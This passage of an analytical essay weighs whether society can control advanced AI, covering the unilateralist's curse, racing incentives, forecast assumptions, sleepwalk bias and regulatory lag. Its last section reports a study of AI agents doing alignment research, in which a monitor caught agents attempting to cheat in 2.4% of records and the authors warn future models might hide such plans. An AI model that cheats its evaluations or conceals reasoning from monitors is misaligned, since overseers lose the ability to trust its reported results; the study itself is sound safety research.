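where F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. At least one of the N goes ahead with a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, refusing 95% of the time corresponds to a V of about −1.64. For a less harmful project, with a V of −1, roughly one person in six makes the mistake, and four people are enough to bring the chance of a mistaken launch to about 50%.

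Nobody in this model is idiotic or selfish. Pinker offers a choice between the gifted and the idiotic, which leaves out people who are usually right. A large enough group of such people will still fail often. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, when many people could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who thought a few rabbits could do little harm, had a dozen or two sent from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

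Aaronson makes a similar objection to Pinker's advice not to build a dangerous machine. He points out that humans built nuclear weapons, for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time. He thinks dangerous AI would be harder to contain, because it would be code that people can copy, and "it would only take one".

### Shared judgements, votes and vetoes

The 64% figure depends on developers deciding independently, but real developers read the same research and use similar tests. If their judgements were perfectly correlated, either all twenty would release the system or none would, and the risk would be 5% however many developers there were.

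Partial correlation gives an intermediate risk. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a flawed test misleads all twenty developers, and they all release the system. Otherwise, each has an independent chance of about 1% of releasing it, so each still refuses 95% of the time overall. The chance of at least one release is then about 22%. Correlation makes an unsafe release less likely, but when the shared test fails, every developer releases the system.

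Rules about who decides can matter more than how wise the deciders are. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of mistakenly judging an unsafe system safe to release, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can release it alone, the chance of an unsafe release is about 23%. If they abide by a majority vote, at least three must make the same mistake, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend votes of this kind, as well as deference to laws and customs that stop people from acting alone.

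A regulator with a veto can do much the same. Suppose the regulator is no wiser than the developers and has a 5% chance of wrongly approving the system, independently of their mistakes. If it makes one decision that binds all twenty, the risk falls from 64% to about 3% (0.64 × 0.05). If it judges each developer's application independently, the risk is about 5%, the same as with a single developer and no regulator. But a regulator that relies on the developers' own tests will tend to make mistakes when they do, so its veto will reduce the risk much less.

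National regulators can recreate the problem among countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. A treaty could bind them all, but if it requires unanimous agreement, a single refusal can sink it. If twenty states must all ratify it and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so, it has only a 36% chance of coming into force. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, since any one party can now block a good project.

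Pinker could reply that advanced societies already have plenty of vetoes. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, partly agrees. A chemist who advances a promising but doubtful molecule does little harm, because later stages of drug development exist to find side effects. Market economies even depend on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society lacks such protection, especially with rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He considers future AI an example of all three, though he did not say this of the AI of 2016.

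Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice, and the critical essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this point. Mavericks and whistleblowers have done a lot of good by acting when most of their peers would have objected. But the historical record contains only mistakes that humanity survived, so it is a poor guide to how much freedom to give people whose mistakes could kill everyone.

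### Races, and safety that nobody pays for

Competition can also lead developers to take risks knowingly, not just by mistake as in these examples. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI, on the assumption that it will be so powerful that each team is tempted to skimp on safety to win. In their model, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

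A much simpler game, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. A developer values winning the race safely at 100 points and a disaster at zero. Against careful rivals, cutting corners guarantees victory but carries a 20% chance of disaster, so its expected value is 80 points. If everyone is careful, all have the same chance of winning, and the value of being careful depends on how many points the developer gives to a rival's safe victory.

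| Developers | Value of a rival's safe victory | Value of being careful if all are | Value of cutting corners alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 85 | 80 |
| 5 | 70 | 76 | 80 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

If two developers are on decent terms, neither has a reason to cut corners while the other is careful. If there are three more developers, or if the original two are bitter enemies, each does better by cutting corners. When both enemies do so, neither gains an advantage, and each can expect only 48 points (0.8 × 60) instead of the 60 they would get if both were careful. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Each developer can foresee this outcome and still be unable to prevent it alone.

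Openness can reduce or increase the risk, depending on what is shared. Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing evidence about whether a project is harmful, but in *Racing to the precipice* the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. Developers who want to reduce the risk might therefore publish their safety findings but not how close they are to building powerful AI.

Even a developer without rivals has a reason to spend too little on safety. The AI researcher David Krueger, commenting on the Toronto debate, calls safety from existential risk "a common good" and expects companies to provide too little of it. Suppose a precaution costs a company $10 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, but only a thousandth of that harm would fall on the company and its customers. The precaution is worth only $1 million to them, so they will not pay for it, even though it is worth a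 hundred times its cost to the world.

The same reasoning weakens LeCun's comparison with turbojets. An engine that fails in flight endangers the airline's own customers, so the airline has a strong reason to demand good engines. An AI system that helped somebody create a plague would mostly harm people who had never used it, so customers who would refuse a product that endangered them might still buy it.

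Pinker imagines people handing over control of the world in one reckless moment. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who argued alongside Bengio, described a more gradual process to Griffiths, in which companies with human managers lose out to companies that use AI, armies with human generals lose to armies without them, and eventually the same happens to governments. People could lose all control this way even if every AI system passed its tests before taking over a job. Tegmark also recalled that thinkers had long advised against connecting powerful AI to the internet or teaching it to write code or manipulate people. He said companies had ignored all of this advice under commercial pressure.

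### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that a society's luck with past inventions may be poor evidence that it can survive the next one. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from common materials. The physicists of the 1930s would have been just as clever, and even if nearly everyone had behaved well, a few people with the wrong motives could have destroyed one city after another.

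He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably solve global collective action problems or stop small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, and people's motives vary so widely that some would misuse a destructive technology.

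This is a problem for Pinker's argument from accident statistics. Engineers made cars and factories safer by learning from many accidents, but nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone. But Bostrom has not shown that AI is a black ball, and smaller accidents could teach people a lot before a large one, as the AI incidents of 2026 may already have done. He also considers alarming remedies, including much more intrusive policing and much stronger global government, and admits that these have dangers of their own. Pinker complains that scares about teenagers assembling bioweapons in their bedrooms already push governments into pointless surveillance.

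### If people can coordinate to build AI

A better defence of Pinker and LeCun is that people who can cooperate on the huge scale needed to build frontier AI might reasonably be expected to cooperate to restrain it. Building it takes chip factories, data centres, power stations, investors and thousands of skilled people. Very few companies can afford all this, and if only three developers could release the unsafe system in the earlier example, the risk would be 14% instead of 64%. Several governments and suppliers could also hold up development. Andrew Ng, the AI entrepreneur who discussed the pause with LeCun, pointed out that governments can make companies shut down their servers, whereas even the most powerful governments cannot switch off an escaped pathogen.

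However, the incentives for building AI and for controlling it are very different. Everyone who supplies a chip or a power station gets paid for it, without having to care about humanity. Restraint costs each participant money and benefits whoever abandons it. Ng himself said that asking laboratories to slow down did not seem practical in such a competitive business, and a pessimist about slowing down would largely agree.

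The number of developers may not stay small either. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun predicted that other companies would match OpenAI's products fairly soon. Once a system leaks or its maker publishes it, people who could never have afforded to build it can run it. On malicious users, LeCun argues that good people are more numerous and better funded, and will have more powerful AI. Byrnes objects that this defense works only if someone has learned how to make powerful AI that stays on its makers' side.

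The charge of contradiction has some merit. Few pessimists hold flatly contradictory beliefs, but they are more likely to move from the claim that nobody is controlling AI to the claim that nobody could. The second claim is doubtful because, as long as frontier AI depends on a few very large and visible facilities, a handful of governments could probably stop its development for a time if they all wanted to. A pessimist who accepts this has to argue that governments will not want to soon enough, or will not trust one another to keep an agreement, and the cleverness of AI engineers has little bearing on either question.

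## Does a forecast of fast progress already assume that nobody will slow it?

A forecast of AGI by 2030 may include a guess about politics as well as technology, because governments or companies could decide to hold AI back before then. An unconditional forecast does include that guess, since it gives the probability that AGI will arrive by 2030 after allowing for everything that might prevent it. A conditional forecast gives the probability that AGI will arrive by then if some stated condition holds, such as no new regulation.

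An unconditional forecast of fast progress includes a forecast that society will not slow AI very much. Someone who believes it and then cites society's failure to slow AI as a separate belief is counting the same thing twice. A forecast that only assumes no slowdown leaves open whether one will happen, so someone confident that governments will step in next year could accept every number in it.

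### What published forecasts assume

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines could do every task, and told them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The researchers gave even odds of this happening by 2047. The question about automating every occupation did not include that assumption, and the answer was 2116. Grace and colleagues list the missing assumption as one possible reason for the gap between the two dates, since some researchers may expect a major disruption to science.

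It is unlikely to be the whole reason. For that, researchers would have to think a disruption so likely and so severe that it pushed the even-odds date back by 69 years. The organisers asked them to think about particular jobs first, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Small changes of wording also have large effects in this survey. Researchers asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away on average, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

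The instruction is also vague about which slowdowns it rules out. A world war would surely count as a major negative disruption of science, but a treaty that limited only the largest AI projects might not, and a researcher who favoured the treaty would be unlikely to call it negative. The 2047 date may therefore include some allowance for regulation, with each respondent deciding how much.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had a similar problem and corrected it in August 2026. Its supplementary material implied that its forecasts allowed for political slowdowns, but its forecasters had not thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. The group decided to forecast from then on what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which it considered more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

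Readers who want an unconditional forecast must now estimate for themselves how likely politics is to slow progress. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 60% chance that an "automated coder" would arrive by January 2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, and that a slowdown would certainly delay the automated coder beyond that date, their unconditional probability would be 42% (0.7 × 0.6).

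When forecasters don't say whether they allow for political delay, their older forecasts are also hard to compare with their newer ones. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If a forecaster's earlier forecast allowed for some political delay and the later one did not, the predicted date could move closer without any news about the technology.

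Lifland and colleagues can expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still call for a slowdown, because their forecast is conditional on nobody slowing progress. They have not predicted that their call will fail. Zvi likewise expects the dates to move later if laboratories or governments take collective action.

### Inferring a missing brake from fast progress

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an effective brake on AI, meaning a deliberate slowdown that really holds it back, at 30%. She gives fast progress an 80% chance without a brake and a 10% chance with one. Her beliefs divide up the possible futures as follows:

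| | Fast progress | Slower progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective brake | 56% | 14% | 70% |
| Effective brake | 3% | 27% | 30% |
| Total | 59% | 41% | 100% |

Her conditional forecast of fast progress, assuming no brake, is 80%. Her unconditional forecast is 59%:

P(fast) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

If she later sees that progress has been fast, Bayes' rule gives the chance that there was no brake:

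P(no brake | fast) = 0.56 / 0.59 ≈ 0.95

So seeing fast progress would raise the probability that nobody slowed AI effectively from 70% to about 95%. Seeing slower progress would raise the probability that somebody did from 30% to about 66%, leaving about a 34% chance that technical obstacles were the cause instead.

Confusing the two kinds of forecast leads to errors in both directions. A reader who takes her 80% as unconditional will be too sure of fast progress. A reader who takes her 59% as conditional, and discounts it again for a possible brake, will get about 44% (0.7 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.1). Readers also can't tell from the 80% how likely she thinks society is to slow progress. A colleague who shared her conditional forecasts but gave an effective brake a 90% chance would also publish 80%, but would put the overall chance of fast progress at only 17%.

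How strongly fast progress suggests that there is no brake depends on how effective a brake would be. In this example, fast progress is eight times as likely without a brake as with one, because an effective brake by definition usually prevents it. If the brake lowered the chance of fast progress from 80% to 60%, seeing fast progress would raise the chance that there is no brake only from 70% to 76%.

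People might decline to slow AI because it looks safe and they want the benefits, so a missing brake isn't always a failure. Suppose the forecaster's 70% for no brake consists of 50% for futures in which society needed one and failed to apply it, and 20% for futures in which nobody needed one. If fast progress is equally likely in both, observing it raises the chance that society failed to apply a needed brake from 50% to about 68%, and the chance that no brake was needed from 20% to about 27%.

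All of this concerns slowing AI, and doesn't settle whether society can steer it or cope with it. Suppose the forecaster thinks steering and coping would together prevent serious harm 60% of the time, regardless of how fast AI progresses or whether anyone slows it. Learning that progress had been fast would make her almost certain that nobody had slowed AI, but she would still put the probability of serious harm at 40%.

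The forms of control may succeed or fail together. A parliament too divided to delay AI may also be too divided to help people who lose their jobs to it. In that case, a failure to slow AI would suggest that society will also cope badly with its effects. But a government might refuse to slow AI because it had good safeguards and trusted them.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Forecasting disaster is also complicated because people may act on the forecast. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes how a prediction of high risk can frighten officials into reducing the risk, while a prediction of low risk can reassure them so much that they let it grow.

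A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that a forecaster can usually still be accurate when officials react to her forecast. Suppose she announces a probability q that AI will cause a disaster, and the true probability after officials react is 0.5 − 0.4q. If she announces 50%, officials work hard and the true risk falls to 30%. If she announces 30%, they relax a little and it is 38%. If she announces about 36%, the true risk is also about 36%, because q = 0.5 − 0.4q when q = 0.5/1.4. At least one accurate forecast exists whenever the true risk changes without jumps as the announced risk changes.

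Governments sometimes do change course abruptly when a forecast reaches a threshold. Suppose a government acts only if the announced risk is at least 40%, and its action cuts the risk from 60% to 10%. Announcing less than 40% leaves the risk at 60%, and announcing 40% or more lowers it to 10%, so no single number can be correct. But a forecaster can say that the risk is 60% without action and 10% with it, which is true whatever the government does. The essay recommends conditional forecasts for this reason, and because they show officials how much they could reduce the risk.

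But conditional forecasts are harder to check. If the government acts, nobody will find out whether the 60% was right. The same problem applies to forecasts that assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible. If a few companies pause for a few weeks and AGI then arrives late, forecasters can argue about whether their condition held.

Unstated assumptions may also account for some of the disagreement about AI risk. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that some people assume strict regulation and heavy spending on safety without saying so, while others assume neither. Two people who put the risk at 60% and 10% could then be answering different questions and otherwise agree. This is plausible, but it is unlikely to explain the whole dispute, since participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project also disagreed about what goals AI systems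 would develop and how easily those systems could kill everyone.

### Sleepwalk bias

In 2016, Schubert proposed the idea of sleepwalk bias, that people underestimate how much others will do to avert a disaster they foresee. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent a revolution. Schubert also had in mind predictions that the world would run out of vital resources. Many of those predictions failed because people found more of the resource or ways to use less of it.

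He proposed two causes. One is that extending a trend takes much less mental effort than working out how millions of people will respond as it becomes alarming. The other is that people confuse predictions with warnings. A doctor who tells a heavy smoker that he will be dead in ten years may only mean that he will die unless he stops smoking. If he stops and lives, her statement was still a good warning, though it was wrong as a prediction.

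People who want action have a reason to blur this distinction. Schubert notes that a warning of what will happen if nobody acts is not very frightening, because everyone knows that somebody probably will act. A flat prediction of disaster is more effective at prompting action, which makes the prediction more likely to turn out false.

In a recent lecture series, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI systems and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He hopes people will do better than that, so quoting the 50% without its condition misrepresents his warning as a prediction. But he still thinks the risk would be exceptionally high with realistic policy responses, so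 allowing for society's reaction does not necessarily make a person an optimist.

Sleepwalk bias could produce both confidence in fast progress and pessimism about control. Someone who extends the trend in AI capabilities and imagines governments and companies carrying on as they are will hold both beliefs without having examined the second. Correcting the mistake would weaken both. If the chance of an effective brake in the earlier example were 50% instead of 30%, the unconditional chance of fast progress would fall from 59% to 45%.

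Schubert considered the bias one reason to be less pessimistic about existential risk, though other reasons might outweigh it. People who study such risks may have already corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected. He also thought it would be dangerous to relax because of it, since optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating. The cartoonist Scott Adams has made the much bolder claim that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming.

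### The Y2K bug

One of Schubert's examples is the Y2K computer bug. To save memory, many programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. People feared that banks, power stations and air traffic control would fail at midnight on 1 January 2000. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the faulty programs. When the date came, there were few serious failures.

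People who did the Y2K repairs tend to think they prevented a disaster. Sceptics reply that countries such as Italy and Russia, which made much less effort, also had few problems at New Year. Defenders of the repairs answer that some of these countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. It is still hard to say how much of the spending was necessary.

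The dispute matters because the episode is an example of sleepwalk bias only if the danger was real and the repairs removed it. In that case, pessimists underestimated how people would respond. If the danger was small, they misjudged the technology instead. We would expect a quiet New Year either way, so the comparison between countries is better evidence. It suggests that at least some of the predictions exaggerated the danger of the bug.

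Even if the repairs did avert a disaster, Y2K was an unusually easy case. Engineers knew the deadline years ahead and understood the fault, and a bank that failed to fix its computers would have suffered for it. Schubert himself thought sleepwalking more likely when people cannot see the danger in time or can do little about it. Nobody knows when AI might become uncontrollable. But Y2K does show that society can cope with a technology without slowing it, since computers kept improving rapidly during the repairs.

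### Disasters that people saw coming

Critics of Schubert's idea gave examples of disasters that happened despite plenty of warning, including the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change. Some apparent successes may also owe a lot to luck. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but there were several close calls, so it is hard to credit the outcome to foresight and care alone.

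These examples show that people sometimes sleepwalk, but Schubert's claim was that people expect sleepwalking more often than it occurs. Neither his examples nor his critics' can establish how often it occurs. A fair test would start with a representative sample of warnings, chosen without regard to how things turned out. For each one, somebody would record how likely the forecaster thought effective action was, then check whether people took it. Forecasters who gave effective action a 30% chance on average would be biased if it came 60% of the time, but not if it came 30% of the time, even though people would still have averted many disasters.

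Nobody has such a sample. The cases people remember are a poor substitute, because false alarms and ignored warnings make better stories than dangers that a committee quietly dealt with.

### Changing the technology and holding society fixed

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained of hysteria about how powerful AI would become and how quickly. He criticised what he calls Hollywood scenarios, in which the world stays the same apart from one new invention. According to Inverse, he cites the economist Tim Harford on the film *Blade Runner*, in which robots can pass for human but the hero still uses a public phone. Brooks expects advanced AI to arrive in a world that earlier technology has already made almost unrecognisable. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017)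 applies his criticism of Hollywood scenarios to the idea of a sudden AI takeover that catches everybody unprepared.

If Brooks is right, people will have had practice with weaker AI systems, and made new laws and defences, before they face a dangerous one. How much practice they get depends on how long the weaker systems are around. Society could change a great deal over thirty years. But if AI goes from useful assistant to superhuman researcher in a year or two, most laws and officials will be the same, and it will be a much smaller mistake to assume that society doesn't change. Brooks' objection is therefore weakest against people who expect the fastest progress. Change might also make society less able to control AI, for example if hospitals and armies came to depend on it.

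Some forecasters try to predict society's reactions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of the coming years with two endings, one where developers slow down and one where they race. When the AI Futures Project checked the scenario in August 2026, it judged that AI was advancing at roughly 70 to 90% of the predicted pace. The scenario's largest error was predicting that public attention would rise. It had not risen at all on the chosen survey measure, although the forecasters suspect the measure was bad. They had also expected China's government to have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and saw no sign of it. In both cases they had expected society to react more than it apparently did, which is the opposite of sleepwalk bias. But public attention is not the same as action, and a merged Chinese project would probably have sped up the race.

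There is also a little evidence that forecasters underestimate society's response. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their risk estimates during the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project cited growing political and public attention, so they may have been correcting a sleepwalk bias. However, an unbiased forecaster would also lower her estimate after good news that she had thought possible but unlikely, and raise it after bad news. Only a long series of revisions, mostly downwards because society kept responding better than she expected, would show that she had been too pessimistic about society from the start.

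## Does faster progress make a technology harder or easier to control?

Faster progress makes a technology harder to control if society's response does not speed up too. People need time to notice a harm, agree on a remedy and put it into force, and the technology keeps changing while they do. But faster progress may also bring better defences and more money to spend on safety.

### Why laws fall behind

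In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn observed that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different rates. Machines usually change first, and the laws, customs and institutions that ought to fit them follow after a delay he called cultural lag. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Factories installed dangerous machinery in the late nineteenth century, but American courts kept applying older rules that made it hard for injured workers to win damages. Most states passed workers' compensation laws only after 1910.

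If the law takes forty years to catch up with each new kind of machine, a country that adopts ten kinds in that time instead of one leaves the same legislators with ten gaps to close.

Acting earlier is difficult because a technology's effects are hard to foresee at first, and once they are plain, the technology is hard to change. David Collingridge described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He recalled that a British Royal Commission in the early days of the motor car thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time people understood what cars would do to cities and the air, they had arranged their homes, jobs and roads around cars. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that people can correct cheaply after a mistake.

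Rapid progress makes the dilemma worse if people come to depend on a technology before they understand it. But it can also make mistakes easier to correct. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a badly designed model need not stay in use for long, whereas a power station runs for decades. Dependence on AI in general is harder to undo. For example, a hospital that has dismissed half its clerks can switch to a better model much more easily than it can go back to paper records.

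In a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, the legal scholar Gary Marchant and his colleagues popularised the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Marchant blamed the law as well as the technology, because many statutes assume that technology won't change, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to revise them. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, apply the idea to AI. Earlier transformative technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to widespread use, but AI capabilities advance noticeably within months. A government that acts too early may stifle useful inventions or lock in bad rules, but if it waits too long it may miss its chance to act. Winter and Bullock recommend building the capacity to govern AI now, before anyone knows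 which rules it will need.

### How much changes during a delay

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly a delay can become serious. The response lag is the time between a credible warning of harm and the first measure that substantially reduces it. If capability doubles every D months and the response lag is L months, then during the lag capability grows by a factor of

G = 2^(L/D)

METR's time horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recently about every four months.

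| Response lag | Growth with a 7-month doubling | Growth with a 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 36 months | 35-fold | 512-fold |
| 60 months | 380-fold | about 33,000-fold |

Suppose that AI systems can complete one-hour tasks when someone warns of a danger, and that a law responding to the warning takes three years to come into force. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will reach 35 hours, nearly a working week, by the time the law takes effect. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 512 hours, or about thirteen weeks of full-time work. To limit the growth to 35-fold at the faster rate, the government would have to cut its response time from 36 months to about 21.

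These figures measure the length of tasks, and danger does not grow in proportion to it. A system that can work for a week is not forty times as dangerous as one that can work for an hour. Some dangers may appear suddenly, when a model acquires the one skill that an attacker lacked, and others may hardly grow at all. The trend may also slow before the response arrives, especially over five years.

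A good rule does not need rewriting each time the technology improves. A law that makes companies pay for the harm their products cause applies to better products without amendment. But a rule that covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing will become outdated quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls roughly threefold a year. At that rate, developers could match today's regulated model in three years with a twenty-seventh of the computing, and the rule would not cover the new model.

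The formula also treats the response lag as fixed, though alarming progress can make governments act sooner. If the lag (L) shrinks in proportion to the doubling time (D), L/D stays the same, and capability grows by the same factor before governments respond. The argument that faster progress weakens control therefore depends on institutions being harder to speed up than AI.

### A century in a decade

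MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human decision-making and institutions are much harder to accelerate than technology. In a thought experiment, they compress the inventions and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this compressed history, the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

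If every process had sped up tenfold, including human thought, the same events would have happened sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology changes as much as it really did over the century but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have to make the same decisions with a tenth of the time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like this because human brains, elections and learning from mistakes over a lifetime will not speed up much.

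MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such rapid change because of how much thinking they estimate AI could contribute to research. They calculate that, as software and models improve, the number of AI systems of a fixed ability that the same hardware can run grows about tenfold a year. The hardware available to run them grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the total number of systems that can be run grows 25-fold. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. They conclude that, soon after AI matches the total research effort of humans, a century's worth of technological progress would probably take less than ten years.

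The conclusion is much less certain than the growth in computing. Researchers who can think 25 times as much still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development, and faster in mathematics and computer science. Slow experiments would delay some weapons as well as some medicines. But software can spread as soon as it works, so the development of cyberattacks may speed up more than that of vaccines.

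AI advisers might help people decide well during the compressed decade, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that it would be worse than an ordinary century. But they argue that some problems would arrive before trustworthy advisers did, and that some agreements have to be made before then too. For example, rivals are more likely to promise to share power while none of them knows who will have it.

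### Inventing is faster than adopting

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor present AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, and they expect society to have far more time. In essence, they argue that AI affects most people only when they use it, and that widespread use takes much longer than invention. In slides on the essay, Narayanan divides this process into four stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor that uses AI. Early adopters try these products, for instance by making simple apps for themselves. People and organisations do not adapt to what the products make possible until the last stage.

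Each stage of putting a model to use adds delay. A model that scores well on a test may still be too unreliable for a product, so Narayanan warns that model evaluations do not measure whether products are useful. Firms then need to retrain staff and reorganise their work. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little for decades, until they redesigned their buildings around electricity. In medicine and other high-risk fields, regulators and insurers slow adoption further.

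If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the lag formula should use the doubling time of adoption rather than capability for most harms. Suppose the number of employers who let AI reject job applicants doubles every 24 months. During a 36-month response lag, that number grows only 2.8-fold (2^1.5), even if the underlying models become 512 times better by some measure. Officials can also study real cases before most employers adopt the practice, which makes the Collingridge dilemma less severe.

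Slow adoption offers much less protection against harms that need only a few users. An attacker who uses AI to design a pathogen doesn't have to wait for hospitals to reorganise. AI companies can also adopt their own models immediately, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that doing so was already speeding up its research in 2026. If so, capability could advance a long way before the rest of the economy caught up.

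*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis on the blog Second Thoughts, examines the assumptions behind Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that transformative effects will take decades, and asks whether developers can build AGI in an "ivory tower". If AI has to learn from long experience in real workplaces, slow adoption will also slow the development of AGI. If developers can create most of what it needs in their own data centres, society may have little practice with advanced AI before the most powerful systems exist. The question is partly empirical, and the rapid automation of AI research counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor. But writing code for an AI company is close to the ideal case for automation, so it is weaker evidence of how soon AI could run a hospital.

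### AI that helps with oversight

AI might also shorten the response lag by doing some of the work of control. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to prepare by building tools that improve collective decisions, including AI that helps them judge evidence or reach agreements. Oversight could then speed up along with the technology.

The best-documented attempts are in alignment research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked how this research could keep up once models were helping to build their successors. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to correct in other models, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and following malicious instructions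 hidden in a document.

For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. If a monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored that model on three to five tests and posted the result where all five agents could see it. The score was the share of the safety gap that the method closed:

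share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model's score from 40 to 88 out of 100 would close 80% of the gap (48/60). Chen and colleagues combined the test scores so that a method that left even one score unimproved received zero overall. They also disqualified any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap depending on the behaviour. They also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours for each proposal. For all seven behaviours the researchers addressed, the agents found a method that beat the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent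 cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The comparison with human researchers overstates the AI agents' advantage. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. But this compares the agents' best result from many attempts with an average of single human attempts. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method for deception did only about 20% better than the best human proposal. The agents also tested and revised their ideas more than a hundred times, which the researchers could not do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest.

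Choosing the best of about 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If all 150 methods were equally good and the random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. The improvement on the unseen test is therefore stronger evidence than the winning scores.

A trial in which a weaker model tried to make a much more powerful one safer is also encouraging. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. If weaker models can correct stronger ones, each generation could help make the next one safe.

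However, Anthropic did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The tests only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and some failures may be too rare or too new for any test to exist. A monitor that read about 1,600 records of the agents' work found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but says future models might not.

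The largest limitation is that Chen and colleagues chose problems with a clear score. They left out harder ones, such as finding out what a model really knows or supervising a system more capable than its supervisors. A person has to judge the agent's answers to these harder problems and may miss its mistakes. These problems would also matter most if AI became much smarter than people.

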